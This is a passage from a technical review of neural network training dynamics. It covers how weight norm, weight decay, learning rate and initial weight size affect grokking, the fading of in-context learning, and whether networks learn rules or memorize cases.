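The formula works well for weight decays between 0.1 and 1.0. Its failures at 0.01 are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because those runs stopped after 15,000 steps, when a decay of 0.01 can have shrunk the norm by only about 14%. The runs would have needed nearly 100,000 steps for the norm to fall as far as it did at a decay of 0.1. The paper attributes the failures to the lack of a gap between the two norms, but the second norm in those runs is just the norm at which training stopped.

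Training did fail under strong weight decay. At a decay of 5.0, the networks never memorized. At 2.0, their norm was already as small as its final value when they memorized, so the formula gives no delay, yet the three runs that generalized were the slowest in the table. Something other than weight shrinkage must have slowed them.

The formula is also weaker outside this sweep. Cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should have made training take 10 times as long, but it took 57 times as long. The delay for modular multiplication was about 3.5 times that for addition, but the difference in norms accounts for a factor of only about 1.2. Because $N_{\text{post}}$ is the norm after generalization, the formula mostly explains a delay after it has happened. The paper's forecasts for 60 runs, which used an estimate of $N_{\text{post}}$ from the first 100 steps after memorization, were off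 by 35% on average and were almost always too long.

The squared norm fell at a rate of about $1.41\,\eta\lambda$ per step. Weight decay alone would give $2\eta\lambda$, because a squared norm shrinks twice as fast as the norm. The paper concludes that AdamW speeds up the decay, but more likely the gradient of the loss was still increasing the norm and slowing its fall.

Nanda and colleagues also found that their transformers took much longer to grok with less weight decay, and *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) reports the same for transformers trained on synthetic reasoning tasks. Notsawo and colleagues proved that the delay is also proportional to $1/(\eta\beta)$ when a penalty of strength $\beta$ encourages sparsity or low matrix rank. The slow second stage therefore does not require a penalty on the weight norm specifically.

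### Holding the norm fixed

To test whether a falling norm causes generalization or merely accompanies it, Truong and colleagues controlled the norm directly. They let a network memorize addition modulo 59, and from then on rescaled all its weights after every step so that the norm stayed at a chosen value. They expressed this value as a multiple $\rho$ of 54.6, the norm at which a freely trained network generalized. Each setting had 16 runs of up to 30,000 steps, and runs with the same seed shared their initial weights and data. These are the median times to generalize:

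| Held norm ($\rho$) | Steps at learning rate 0.001 | Steps at learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (0.85) | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 (1.00) | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (1.15) | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (1.30) | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalized at every norm, so there is no threshold they had to cross. But a higher norm made them much slower. Between 0.85 and 1.15, the times closely follow

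$$T \propto e^{\alpha\rho}, \qquad \alpha \approx 7.5 .$$

Raising the norm by 10% of the reference value multiplies the time by $e^{0.75}$, or about 2.1.

Truong and colleagues say that the time increases about 19-fold between norms of 0.85 and 1.30, but 1.30 is outside the range of this fit. From 0.85 to 1.15, the measured time increases 9-fold, and the formula gives 9.5-fold. Extended to 1.30, the formula would give a 29-fold increase, well above what they measured. In a denser set of runs, the times followed the exponential up to a norm of 1.25 and then fell below it. The effect is still large. By comparison, an eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened training by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

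At a learning rate of 0.001, none of the runs with the norm held at 1.30 generalized in the first 20,000 steps. In an earlier report limited to 20,000 steps, Truong and colleagues concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. Longer runs showed that a high norm only delays grokking, though an even higher norm might prevent it.

The delay depended on how large the weight norm stayed. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them train freely had little effect, because training soon returned the norm to its usual path. Repeated rescaling did not itself cause the delay, since networks held at 1.00 took about as long as unconstrained ones.

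Truong and colleagues also argue that weight decay can't produce the slow, high-norm states. But their comparison runs used only decays of 1 or more, and another of their networks, trained with a decay of 0.3, generalized at a norm of 63, which is one of the values at which they held the norm fixed. The experiment shows that the norm affects when the switch happens, but it doesn't show that ordinary training can't reach these states.

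The exponential also held for moduli of 41, 53 and 71, with nearly the same $\alpha$. At modulus 31, a network held at 0.85 did not generalize within the time allowed, which suggests that the rule holds only above some minimum norm. In a one-layer attention model without normalization, $\alpha$ was about 15, so a 10% higher norm made the wait nearly five times as long. The value 7.5 therefore applies to one kind of network, and Truong and colleagues have no theory that derives it.

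### Why one delay is logarithmic and the other exponential

The two laws are compatible because they describe different delays. The logarithmic law gives the time weight decay takes to bring the norm from one value to another, which grows slowly with the norm. When the norm cannot fall, the time a network takes to generalize grows very fast with the norm, as the exponential law describes.

Suppose a free network and a held network both start with a norm 30% above the reference value. With $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, decay alone would bring the free network down to the reference value in about 260 steps, after which it could learn at the faster pace. The held network learns at the slow pace throughout, which took nearly 28,000 steps.

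In ordinary training, the norm falls while the network builds the rule. The network makes little progress while its norm is high and speeds up as the norm falls. This would explain why free networks generalize within a narrow band of norms even though none of those norms is required. It would also explain some of the logarithmic formula's errors, because the formula includes the time for the norm to fall but not the time to build the rule afterward.

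This pattern does not hold for every task. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few bits of a longer string, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* found no delay in any of 15 runs, and the norm rose after the network had fitted its data. Truong and colleagues did find a delay on a version of this task. In their experiments, holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening the weight decay, and the norm at grokking varied with the amount of data.

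### Grokking with a rising norm or without decay

Several experiments contradict the idea that the norm must fall. *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks* (Golechha, 2024) reports that networks trained on handwritten digits and film reviews generalized far outside the Goldilocks zone. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its norm increased. They attribute the delay in generalization to how late the network begins to change its internal features, which depends on how training starts.

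The weight norm can also fail to distinguish networks that generalize from those that don't. *Deep Grokking* (2024) compared two networks of the same depth trained on datasets of different sizes. Their test accuracy differed clearly, but their norms fell smoothly along nearly the same curve.

Although weight decay isn't necessary for grokking, many networks failed to grok without it. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced many of these failures to rounding. Once a network has fitted its data, training keeps scaling up the logits to lower the loss. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the sum inside the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is roughly the margin, rounds to exactly 1 once $m$ passes about 17. The computed loss is then zero, the gradient for the correct answer disappears, and learning stops.

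Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly. Before this change, a network trained without weight decay on 40% of the pairs modulo 113 had stayed at chance level. With the new function, it generalized while its norm rose substantially. In another test, they removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, which does little except scale up the logits. A transformer trained this way on modular subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no period of pure memorization.

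These results show that decay keeps the logits small enough for learning to continue, a role separate from choosing between mechanisms. They don't rule out an effect of the norm, because removing the part of the gradient that points along the weights also removes most of the norm's growth. The fast generalization in the second test therefore fits the results of Truong and colleagues.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it corrects the rounding error without changing the loss function. On the task $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97, a two-layer network without decay reached 61% test accuracy before the error set in and cut it to 23%. With the correction, accuracy continued to rise to 85%. With both the correction and a decay of 0.2, networks reached 100%. The corrected runs with and without decay also differed in another optimizer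 setting, so decay may not account for all of the remaining gap. Rounding explains much of the failure without decay, but perhaps not all of it.

### Effective learning rate and layer normalization

A large norm might slow learning simply because each update then changes the weights by a smaller proportion. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* calls this proportion the effective learning rate. For a network whose output does not depend on the overall size of its weights, it is

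$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2}\ \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad \tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|}\ \text{ for Adam.}$$

Weight decay raises the effective learning rate by shrinking the weight norm, and a higher learning rate raises it directly. In a transformer trained on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 117, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues found that the learning rate affected grokking more than weight decay did, and that strong decay could make up for a low learning rate. They could also choose when to trigger grokking by raising the learning rate. Networks that had trained for several hundred thousand steps at a low rate generalized after they raised it to 0.01, but not after they raised it to only 0.001.

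The effective learning rate cannot fully explain how the norm affects timing in the held networks. Raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.15 lowered the effective learning rate by about a quarter but made generalization nine times slower, while directly increasing the learning rate eightfold changed the timing far less. In these networks, larger weights also produce larger logits, so the norm changes what the network computes as well as how fast it learns.

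Layer normalization removes this second effect by rescaling the signals inside a network to a standard size. Doubling the weights in front of such a layer doubles the incoming signals, and the layer then undoes the doubling. The output stays the same, and only the effective learning rate changes.

When Truong and colleagues added layer normalization to their attention model, the total norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17% with the amount of training data, because much of that norm no longer affected the model's answers. The weights after the last normalization layer still set the size of the logits, and their norm varied by only 3 to 5%. Holding the norm of any one group of weights above its usual value delayed generalization by at most about a factor of two, but the exponential law returned when layer normalization was removed.

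In Lyle and colleagues' experiments, the networks that generalized quickly at a fixed norm had no layer normalization, and the same treatment failed completely in a network with it. The normalization layers' adjustable scales made the inputs to the attention mechanism too large, and the fixed norm kept the network from compensating. Once decay also shrank these scales, the network generalized. A high effective learning rate therefore isn't enough if the network is stuck in a part of the loss landscape where useful changes are hard to make.

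### Norm growth in language models

Language models normally contain normalization layers, so their total weight norm is less informative about their behavior than in the small networks above. The norm also tends to grow when developers use little weight decay. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) documented this growth in T5, an early language model from Google. According to Merrill's 2021 survey, *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, T5's norm grew roughly as the square root of training time, so training four times as long roughly doubles it.

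Merrill and colleagues proved that as a transformer's weights grow, its attention heads, the components that decide which earlier words to draw on, put almost all their attention on the highest-scoring positions. In trained models, some heads attend to a few nearby positions, while others average over many, which lets a model count. The weight norm may affect which kind of mechanism a model learns, but they compared trained models with untrained ones and did not vary the norm alone.

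Prieto and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by D'Angelo and colleagues that, in language models, weight decay raises the effective learning rate and avoids rounding problems in training that mixes high and low numerical precision. The rounding failure seen in grokking is probably rare in these models, since it involves extreme margins, which Barron and colleagues note are uncommon in large-scale training. None of these studies tested whether the exponential delay occurs in a language model.

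### Changing when a mechanism wins and changing which one wins

In Truong and colleagues' experiment, the weight norm affected when the networks generalized but not whether they did. But if developers stop training before a network generalizes, they are left with one that memorizes. At a learning rate of 0.001, a network held at a norm of 71 still relies on memorized answers after 20,000 steps, though it would probably generalize within another 10,000 or so.

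Other conditions change which mechanism wins, no matter how long training lasts. Below the critical dataset size, networks that had already learned the rule went back to memorizing. In the sparse linear problem studied by Notsawo and colleagues, ordinary weight decay led to the wrong solution, and training longer did not help.

Weight decay can also affect how long the winning mechanism lasts. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without decay grokked while its norm kept rising, but much later it stopped generalizing. An otherwise identical network with a decay of 0.01 stayed accurate. This difference would not have shown up in a test soon after both networks grokked.

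A single run that ends in memorization therefore can't show whether the network would eventually have switched to the general rule. Longer training can reveal a late switch. Another test is to start a network with the rule already in place, as Varma and colleagues did, and see whether training keeps it.

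## Learning from the prompt against learning into the weights

In grokking, a network memorizes first and generalizes later. Transformers can also do the reverse. They can first develop in-context learning, a general strategy in which the model uses examples in its prompt to handle a new task without changing its weights. They can later replace it with in-weights learning, in which the model recalls answers stored in its weights during training.

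Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, compared learning from the prompt with learning into the weights, using images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image that the network had to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, in different handwriting, so the network could copy the label from one of them. Every character kept its label throughout training, so the network could also ignore the prompt and recall the label from its weights. Both strategies give the right answer on every training input.

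The strategies give different answers on other inputs. Suppose that in training character X always has the label 23 and character Y the label 24, and that the network must now label an X:

| Test | Prompt | Copying gives | Recall gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | X and Y, relabeled 0 and 1 at random | X's new label | a guess between 0 and 1 |
| No match | other characters with their usual labels | a wrong label | 23 |
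| Swapped labels | X labeled 24, Y labeled 23 | 24 | 23 |

### How copying appears and fades

Singh and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with Adam on 1,600 characters, with 20 images of each. Without regularization, accuracy on the new-label test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. Accuracy on the no-match test rose very slowly. The runs lasted up to 50 million steps, whereas Stephanie Chan and others had stopped a similar experiment in 2022 after 500,000 steps, when copying still looked permanent.

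The network could store the label of each character, but it was not memorizing whole inputs. Even the longest runs covered only about 1.6 billion of more than $10^{27}$ possible sequences.

Wider networks kept copying for longer, but deeper ones did not. To find out why width mattered, Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Extra width consistently improved recall but not copying, so wide networks probably keep copying for longer because the two strategies compete less for space. Copying also faded more slowly when there were more characters to memorize or when some characters were moderately rarer than others, but it never appeared when the distribution was very uneven.

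### Regularizing the whole network or one part of it

Singh and colleagues then added an L2 penalty on all the weights except those of the normalization layers. As they raised its strength, copying faded less. At moderate strengths, copying did not fade before training ended, while recall rose slightly and then faded. Above a strength of about $10^{-4}$, copying faded again, but recall did not develop either, so the penalty was probably too strong for both. They ran each setting only twice. They also used coupled decay with Adam, so the same strengths may not have the same effects with AdamW.

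They concluded that copying needs a smaller weight norm than recall, which would make copying the more efficient mechanism in Varma and colleagues' sense, but they did not measure the two norms.

They also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the prompt, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Copying faded less when they applied decay only to the MLP layers or only to the image encoder. It still faded when they applied decay only to the attention layers. Earlier research had found that MLP layers store facts, so decay on these layers probably makes recall harder while leaving copying mostly unaffected.

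The layer experiment is weak evidence about which mechanism has the smaller norm, because a penalty on only one mechanism's weights favors the other regardless of which is more efficient. The runs with a penalty on all the weights are better evidence for the claim about norms.

### An equation for the strength of copying

Nguyen and Reddy (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*. In their model, copying fades only with a penalty on the attention part.

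Their items are random lists of 63 numbers, each with a label of $+1$ or $-1$. The prompt contains 100 labeled items, including an exact copy of the one the network must label. In their simplified network, an attention part copies and an MLP recalls, and the network adds the two logits. Let $w$ be what copying contributes to the margin once it works well, and $\phi$ what recall contributes for a given item. The loss on that item is $\log(1+e^{-(\phi+w)})$, which is close to $e^{-\phi}e^{-w}$ when the margin is large. With a penalty of strength $\lambda_w$ on $w$ alone, the quantity to minimize is

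$$L \approx c\,e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda_w}{2}w^2, \qquad c = \text{the average of } e^{-\phi} \text{ over all items.}$$

The number $c$ starts near 1 and falls toward zero as the MLP memorizes the labels. Gradient descent changes $w$ at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = c\,e^{-w} - \lambda_w w .$$

Without the penalty, only the first term remains. It is always positive, so $w$ keeps growing, though more and more slowly. Copying therefore never fades, even if recall grows too.

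With the penalty, $w$ settles where the two terms balance:

$$w\,e^{w} = \frac{c}{\lambda_w}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks as the MLP memorizes, so $w$ must shrink with it. For $\lambda_w = 0.001$, and assuming for simplicity that recall contributes equally for every item, the equation gives:

| $c$ | Margin from recall | Margin from copying ($w$) | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
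| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.1 | 9.3 |

The total margin on the training items rises from each row of the table to the next, so the training loss does not reveal any decline in copying. But the MLP has no stored label for new items, so there the network depends on $w$. Copying fades roughly when $c$ falls to the size of $\lambda_w$. This takes a long time because the factor $e^{-w}$ also shrinks the gradient that drives memorizing.

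Nguyen and Reddy also found that copying faded in a less simplified one-layer transformer when they applied stronger weight decay to attention than to the MLP. Increasing the decay on attention made copying fade sooner, and very strong decay could stop it from forming.

### How the two results fit together

Which mechanism wins depends on which one's weights are decayed. Decay on the MLP layers weakens recall and helps copying persist, as in the 2023 experiments. Decay on the attention part weakens copying once recall can take over, as in Nguyen and Reddy's model. A single decay setting for the whole network weakens both mechanisms, and the balance depends on how much weight each one needs.

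Singh and colleagues saw fading even with no penalty, which the equation rules out. Nguyen and Reddy call the 2023 observations puzzling and suggest that in larger networks it is hard to separate the effects of one regularization setting on different mechanisms. Their suggestion cannot explain fading when the penalty is zero.

A difference between the tasks can probably explain why the results differ. Nguyen and Reddy's prompt contains an exact copy of the item, while the prompt in Singh and colleagues (2023) contains other drawings of the same character. Singh and colleagues suspected that attention can't match different drawings perfectly, which would leave copying with a slightly higher loss than recall. In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues put the exact image into the prompt, and copying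 persisted. Copying also showed no decline in a larger 12-layer network, although at that size it had not fully disappeared in the comparison run with different drawings either.

Learning from the prompt seems to fade for two separate reasons. Recall can win because it reaches a lower loss, or because a penalty shrinks the weights used for copying.

The first cause also explains why the strength of the L2 penalty mattered. Recall fits the training data better than copying, so $\lambda$ can decide between them, as with the wrong labels in Doshi and colleagues' experiments. The difference in loss is small, so even a weak penalty could preserve copying. If recall lowers the average loss by 0.001 but adds 100 to the squared norm, it gives the lower total only if $\lambda$ is below 0.00002.

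If copying does need smaller weights, it is the more efficient mechanism, and training without a penalty moved away from it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent favors the more efficient mechanism even without weight decay, but any such preference was too weak in these runs to outweigh a small difference in loss.

### Strategies that share parts

The 2025 follow-up trained a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers on 12,800 characters, again using Adam. Prompts contained only two labeled images. Copying appeared and faded in this network too, although its training settings included no weight decay.

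The strategy that replaced copying still relied on the prompt. The finished network had memorized which label belongs to each character, but it used this knowledge to find the label in the prompt and copy it from there. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, the network was right only 0.08% of the time, against 0.008% by chance. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong image, the network picked it over the other label 98.7% of the time. The 2023 experiments had given early signs of the same behavior. A network that scores low on the no-match test may therefore still have memorized a lot.

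Copying and this hybrid strategy use the same second layer but differ in the first. In copying, the first layer passes information from each image to the label that follows it. The second layer then finds the label whose image matches the last image and copies that label to the output. In the hybrid, label positions in the first layer attend mainly to themselves.

Singh and colleagues (2025) tested this by combining weights from different moments in one training run. They gave earlier versions of the network the second layer and output weights from the end of training. After the initial plateau, the combined networks behaved much like the originals, copying or using the hybrid when the originals did. When they instead held the first layer and input weights fixed from one moment, the network's behavior hardly changed from then on, so the switch happened in the first layer.

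The shared layer also helps copying form. When labels were reshuffled for every prompt, so that only copying could solve the task, a new network made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the trained second layer of a network that had ended with the hybrid strategy.

That second layer might have been useful only because its network had once copied. So Singh and colleagues repeated the test with layers from a network trained on data that only the hybrid could solve. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still allowed copying to form, but earlier and later ones did not. When the researchers moved networks from this run to the standard data, copying appeared briefly in those from early in training, but not in those that had fully learned the hybrid.

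They summarize these effects in a small model with four lists of numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, whose targets carry a star:

$$L = \big(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\big)\,\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\|a\otimes d\|^2 .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the next. Copying uses $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the hybrid uses $d$, $b$ and $c$, so progress on $b$ and $c$ helps both. The last term penalizes having $a$ and $d$ at the same time. Copying forms faster because $a$ has only 20 entries, while $d$ has 160. With $\mu = 0.1$, perfect copying still leaves some loss, and $d$ eventually displaces $a$, whereas copying stays if $\mu = 0$. This prediction led to the experiment with exact images.

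In this network, a strategy can form partly because its eventual replacement is developing alongside it, so removing the replacement may not help it. The replacement, a hybrid strategy, does not need the same help, since it still formed when Singh and colleagues blocked copying throughout training. Selective decay is also harder to use when strategies share parts. This network memorized without any MLP layers, and decay on its second layer would affect both strategies, though Singh and colleagues did not test selective decay on it.

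### When memorizing predicts better

A network that relies on its prompt can still depend on memorized information. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ fixed Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The general mechanism counts which states have followed the current state earlier in the prompt. The memorizing mechanism uses the prompt to identify which of the $K$ chains produced it, then uses that chain's memorized probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the network's internal summary of one chain while it processed a sequence from another, the network's predictions followed the inserted chain.

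With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorized before the counting mechanism could form. With between 94 and roughly 7,000, it counted first and memorized later. With more than that, it should keep counting indefinitely.

The lower boundary depends on how fast the network learns each mechanism. Slowing only the counting mechanism's learning, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled this boundary, and speeding up memorization by telling the network which chain it was reading raised it tenfold. The upper boundary seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. The upper boundary's value is less certain because Gibson and colleagues extrapolated it from how long counting lasted, and a second method gave about 5,000.

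Counting fades because memorizing predicts the training sequences better. A network that has memorized the possible chains can identify the right one from a short prompt, while counting needs a longer prompt. Gibson and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.001 in their main runs, so they did not measure its effect on the switch from counting to memorizing.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, derive a similar switch for each item separately. Recall error falls as the network sees an item more often, while irrelevant examples in the prompt keep copying error above a certain level. In their small transformers, copying faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones, so for a time the network used both strategies. With noisy enough inputs, recall stayed unreliable and copying did not fade.

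Other explanations of fading do not involve a contest between a copying circuit and a recall circuit. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports fading in a one-layer transformer that never forms the usual copying circuit, and attributes the fading to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that a model is learning the memorizing solution from the start, and that an early, simplified version of it happens to approximate the general solution until the model adds detail. If so, the general behavior fades without any separate mechanism losing. This explanation would not easily fit the character experiments, because Singh and colleagues located a specific change in the first layer.

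### Evidence from large language models

None of these experiments shows in-context learning rising and then fading while a large language model trains. Singh and colleagues (2023), who did not test such models, suggest that the huge vocabulary of natural language, much of it rare, may delay the fading beyond the length of ordinary training runs. Their experiments with word embeddings from the Llama language models came closer to real language, and copying faded whenever it appeared, but the networks were still small and the task was matching labels.

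The most direct evidence comes from Chan and colleagues, who fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live. They then stated in the prompt that a person lived in a different, invented city. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorized city instead, and even when it did not, fine-tuning had made the memorized answer more likely.

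This shows that memorized facts can override the prompt in a real language model. But the model had just learned those facts, which is different from gradually losing a general ability over a long training run. Chan and colleagues also did not vary weight decay, so it remains unknown whether applying it to particular layers would protect in-context learning in a model like this.

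## Starting weight size and the choice between rules and memorized cases

A network's weights start as random numbers, and developers choose how large these numbers typically are. This choice can determine whether the network learns a rule or memorizes cases.

Suppose a network has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and outputs $uvx$. The first weight forms an internal feature, $ux$, and the second turns that feature into the output. Training has to raise the output at $x=1$ by 1. If both weights start at 10, they only need to grow to about 10.05, a change of 0.5%. If both start at 0.1, they need to grow to about 1.005, ten times their starting value.

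A large network with large initial weights can fit its data while its internal features barely change, which researchers call lazy training. With small initial weights, it has to build new features, which they call feature learning or rich training.

### Grokking as a move out of lazy training

In lazy training, the output stays close to a linear function of the weights $\theta$:

$$f(\theta,x) \approx f(\theta_0,x) + \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

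The gradients at the starting weights $\theta_0$ act as a fixed set of features, and training only learns how much of each to use. The effect of one training example $x$ on another input $x'$ depends on the neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x').$$

The random starting weights fix this kernel, so a lazy network generalizes well only if its random features happen to suit the task.

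*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* explains grokking as a late move from lazy training, where features barely change, to feature learning. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network to compute the square of one weighted sum of $D$ inputs. Learning this with fixed features takes on the order of $D^2$ examples, but a network that learns features needs only on the order of $D$. Between these two amounts, a network that starts lazy can fit its training data early but can't generalize until its features change. In their runs, the network first moved toward a linear fit, which raised its test loss, and only later aligned its weights with those in the target sum.

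They controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant $\alpha$. A large $\alpha$ lets tiny weight changes produce large output changes, which makes training lazy without enlarging the initial weights. Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay before generalization, and lowering it far enough removed the delay. Lowering $\alpha$ also removed grokking in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, and in an MNIST network that Liu and colleagues had made grok by enlarging its initial weights, even though its weights stayed large. In the squared-sum task, doubling the initial weights had about the same effect as quadrupling $\alpha$.

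These results suggest that a large initial norm delays generalization mainly because it makes training lazy. They also suggest another role for weight decay. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, it can start or speed up the move from the lazy solution to the rich one.

Lazy and rich training are two ends of a range, and the rich end isn't always better. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that networks trained between the two extremes generalize best on some tasks.

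### The initialization rate

To compare networks of different widths, researchers often describe the size of the initial weights by an initialization rate $\gamma$. They draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{d^{\gamma}},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer. A higher $\gamma$ therefore means smaller weights. For a layer with 400 inputs, each of typical size 1:

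| $\gamma$ | Standard deviation of the weights | Typical size of a neuron's summed input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.166 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

The last column is $\sqrt{400}\,\sigma$ because random contributions partly cancel. At $\gamma = 0.5$, signals keep their size from one layer to the next, so common initialization methods use roughly this value.

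### A held-out pair that tells two mechanisms apart

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, tested the effect of $\gamma$ on a task with four operations. The symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. Each input contains a number followed by two of these symbols, along with irrelevant numbers, and the network has to apply both operations. For example, 23 followed by 1 and 2 gives 29.

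Fourteen of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols had correct answers in training. The pair (3, 4) was deliberately given a wrong answer, $x-6$ instead of $x-10$, and the pair (4, 3) never appeared in training.

The wrong answer makes the test informative. Since the order of additions and subtractions doesn't matter, a network could normally get (4, 3) right by treating it as the same pair as (3, 4). Here, a network that takes this shortcut outputs $x-6$, while one that applies the two operations outputs $x-10$, although both fit all the training data. For the number 50, their answers are 44 and 40.

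Networks with small initial weights tended to answer $x-10$, while those with larger ones tended to answer $x-6$. With very large initial weights, deep networks did badly on new inputs even for pairs they had trained on. A version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, showed a similar pattern when trained on this task. The main results may make the division look cleaner than it is, because Zhang and colleagues trained each network at nine learning rates and reported the best accuracy for each answer separately.

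They also found different mechanisms inside the networks. In a two-layer network that answered $x-6$, the first layer combined the two symbols, which gave (3, 4) and (4, 3) nearly the same internal representation. The second layer then brought in the number. In a network that answered $x-10$, the first layer brought the number to each symbol separately, and the second combined the results.

Their explanation is that a network with small weights starts with little capacity and adds only as much as it needs. Learning four operations takes fewer separate mappings than learning ten unordered pairs, and far fewer than storing every case. The network that learns pairs has still partly generalized, since it has learned that order doesn't matter, but it hasn't learned the operations.

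### Varying initial size and weight decay together

In a follow-up, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, left out both (3, 4) and (4, 3) and gave correct answers for the other 14 pairs. They trained a ten-layer GPT-2 network across a grid of initialization rates and weight decays, with three runs at each setting, and measured accuracy on the two missing pairs. The networks fell into three groups, shown here with example values of $\gamma$ from a smaller two-layer network at a decay of 0.01:

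| Example $\gamma$ | New inputs, familiar pairs | Missing pairs | What the network seems to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | poor | poor | individual cases |
| 0.5 | good | poor | one mapping per pair |
| 0.8 | good | good | the separate operations |

Raising either $\gamma$ or the weight decay moved networks toward the last row. An ordinary test on familiar pairs would not have distinguished the last two rows.

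Zhang and colleagues (2025) also tested the prediction that if networks with small initial weights learn operations, exceptions should slow them down. As the researchers increased the share of pairs whose answers broke the rule, these networks needed more training to fit the data, while networks with larger initial weights needed about the same amount as before. The pairs that shared operations with the exceptions also took longer to learn. This slowdown is better evidence that the networks learn operations than accuracy alone, because exceptions should not slow down a network that stores each pair separately.

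Smaller initial weights helped outside arithmetic too. An image generator trained on a few combinations of size, color and shape was asked for a small red circle, a combination it had never seen, and drew a small triangle. With smaller initial weights, it drew the circle. On SCAN and COGS, two language tasks that require new combinations of familiar parts, models with small initial weights and strong weight decay did better than models with large initial weights and weak decay. Both settings changed at once, so the language results don't show how much each contributed.

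### How weight decay aligns neurons after a large start

In the networks that learned the operations, the incoming weights of many neurons pointed in a few shared directions. Researchers call this condensation. Neurons whose weights point the same way act as one. For example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1),$$

so a condensed network computes much like a narrower one.

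Small initial weights are a known cause of condensation. Weight decay can also produce it when the initial weights are large, but the reason isn't obvious, since shrinking all of a neuron's weights by the same factor doesn't change their direction. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, explain it in three stages. Their main example is a network with 200 hidden neurons,

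$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{200} a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k x + b_k),$$

which they trained on four points with $\gamma = 0.4$ and a weight decay of $\lambda = 0.001$.

The network first fits the data quickly. Training loss reached its minimum at step 447, while the neurons still pointed in many directions. But weight decay keeps the fit from being perfect. The remaining error $e$ on the training targets $y$ is approximately

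$$e \approx -\lambda\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

where $K$ is now the table of kernel values between training examples and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Weight decay then shrinks each neuron's amplitude, which is the size of its contribution to the output. This shrinks $K$, which increases the remaining error. With one example, a target of 1 and $\lambda = 0.001$, the error grows from 0.0001 to 0.001 as $K$ falls from 10 to 1. The gradient of this error turns the neurons toward a few preferred directions, and does so more strongly as the error grows, so weight decay turns the neurons indirectly.

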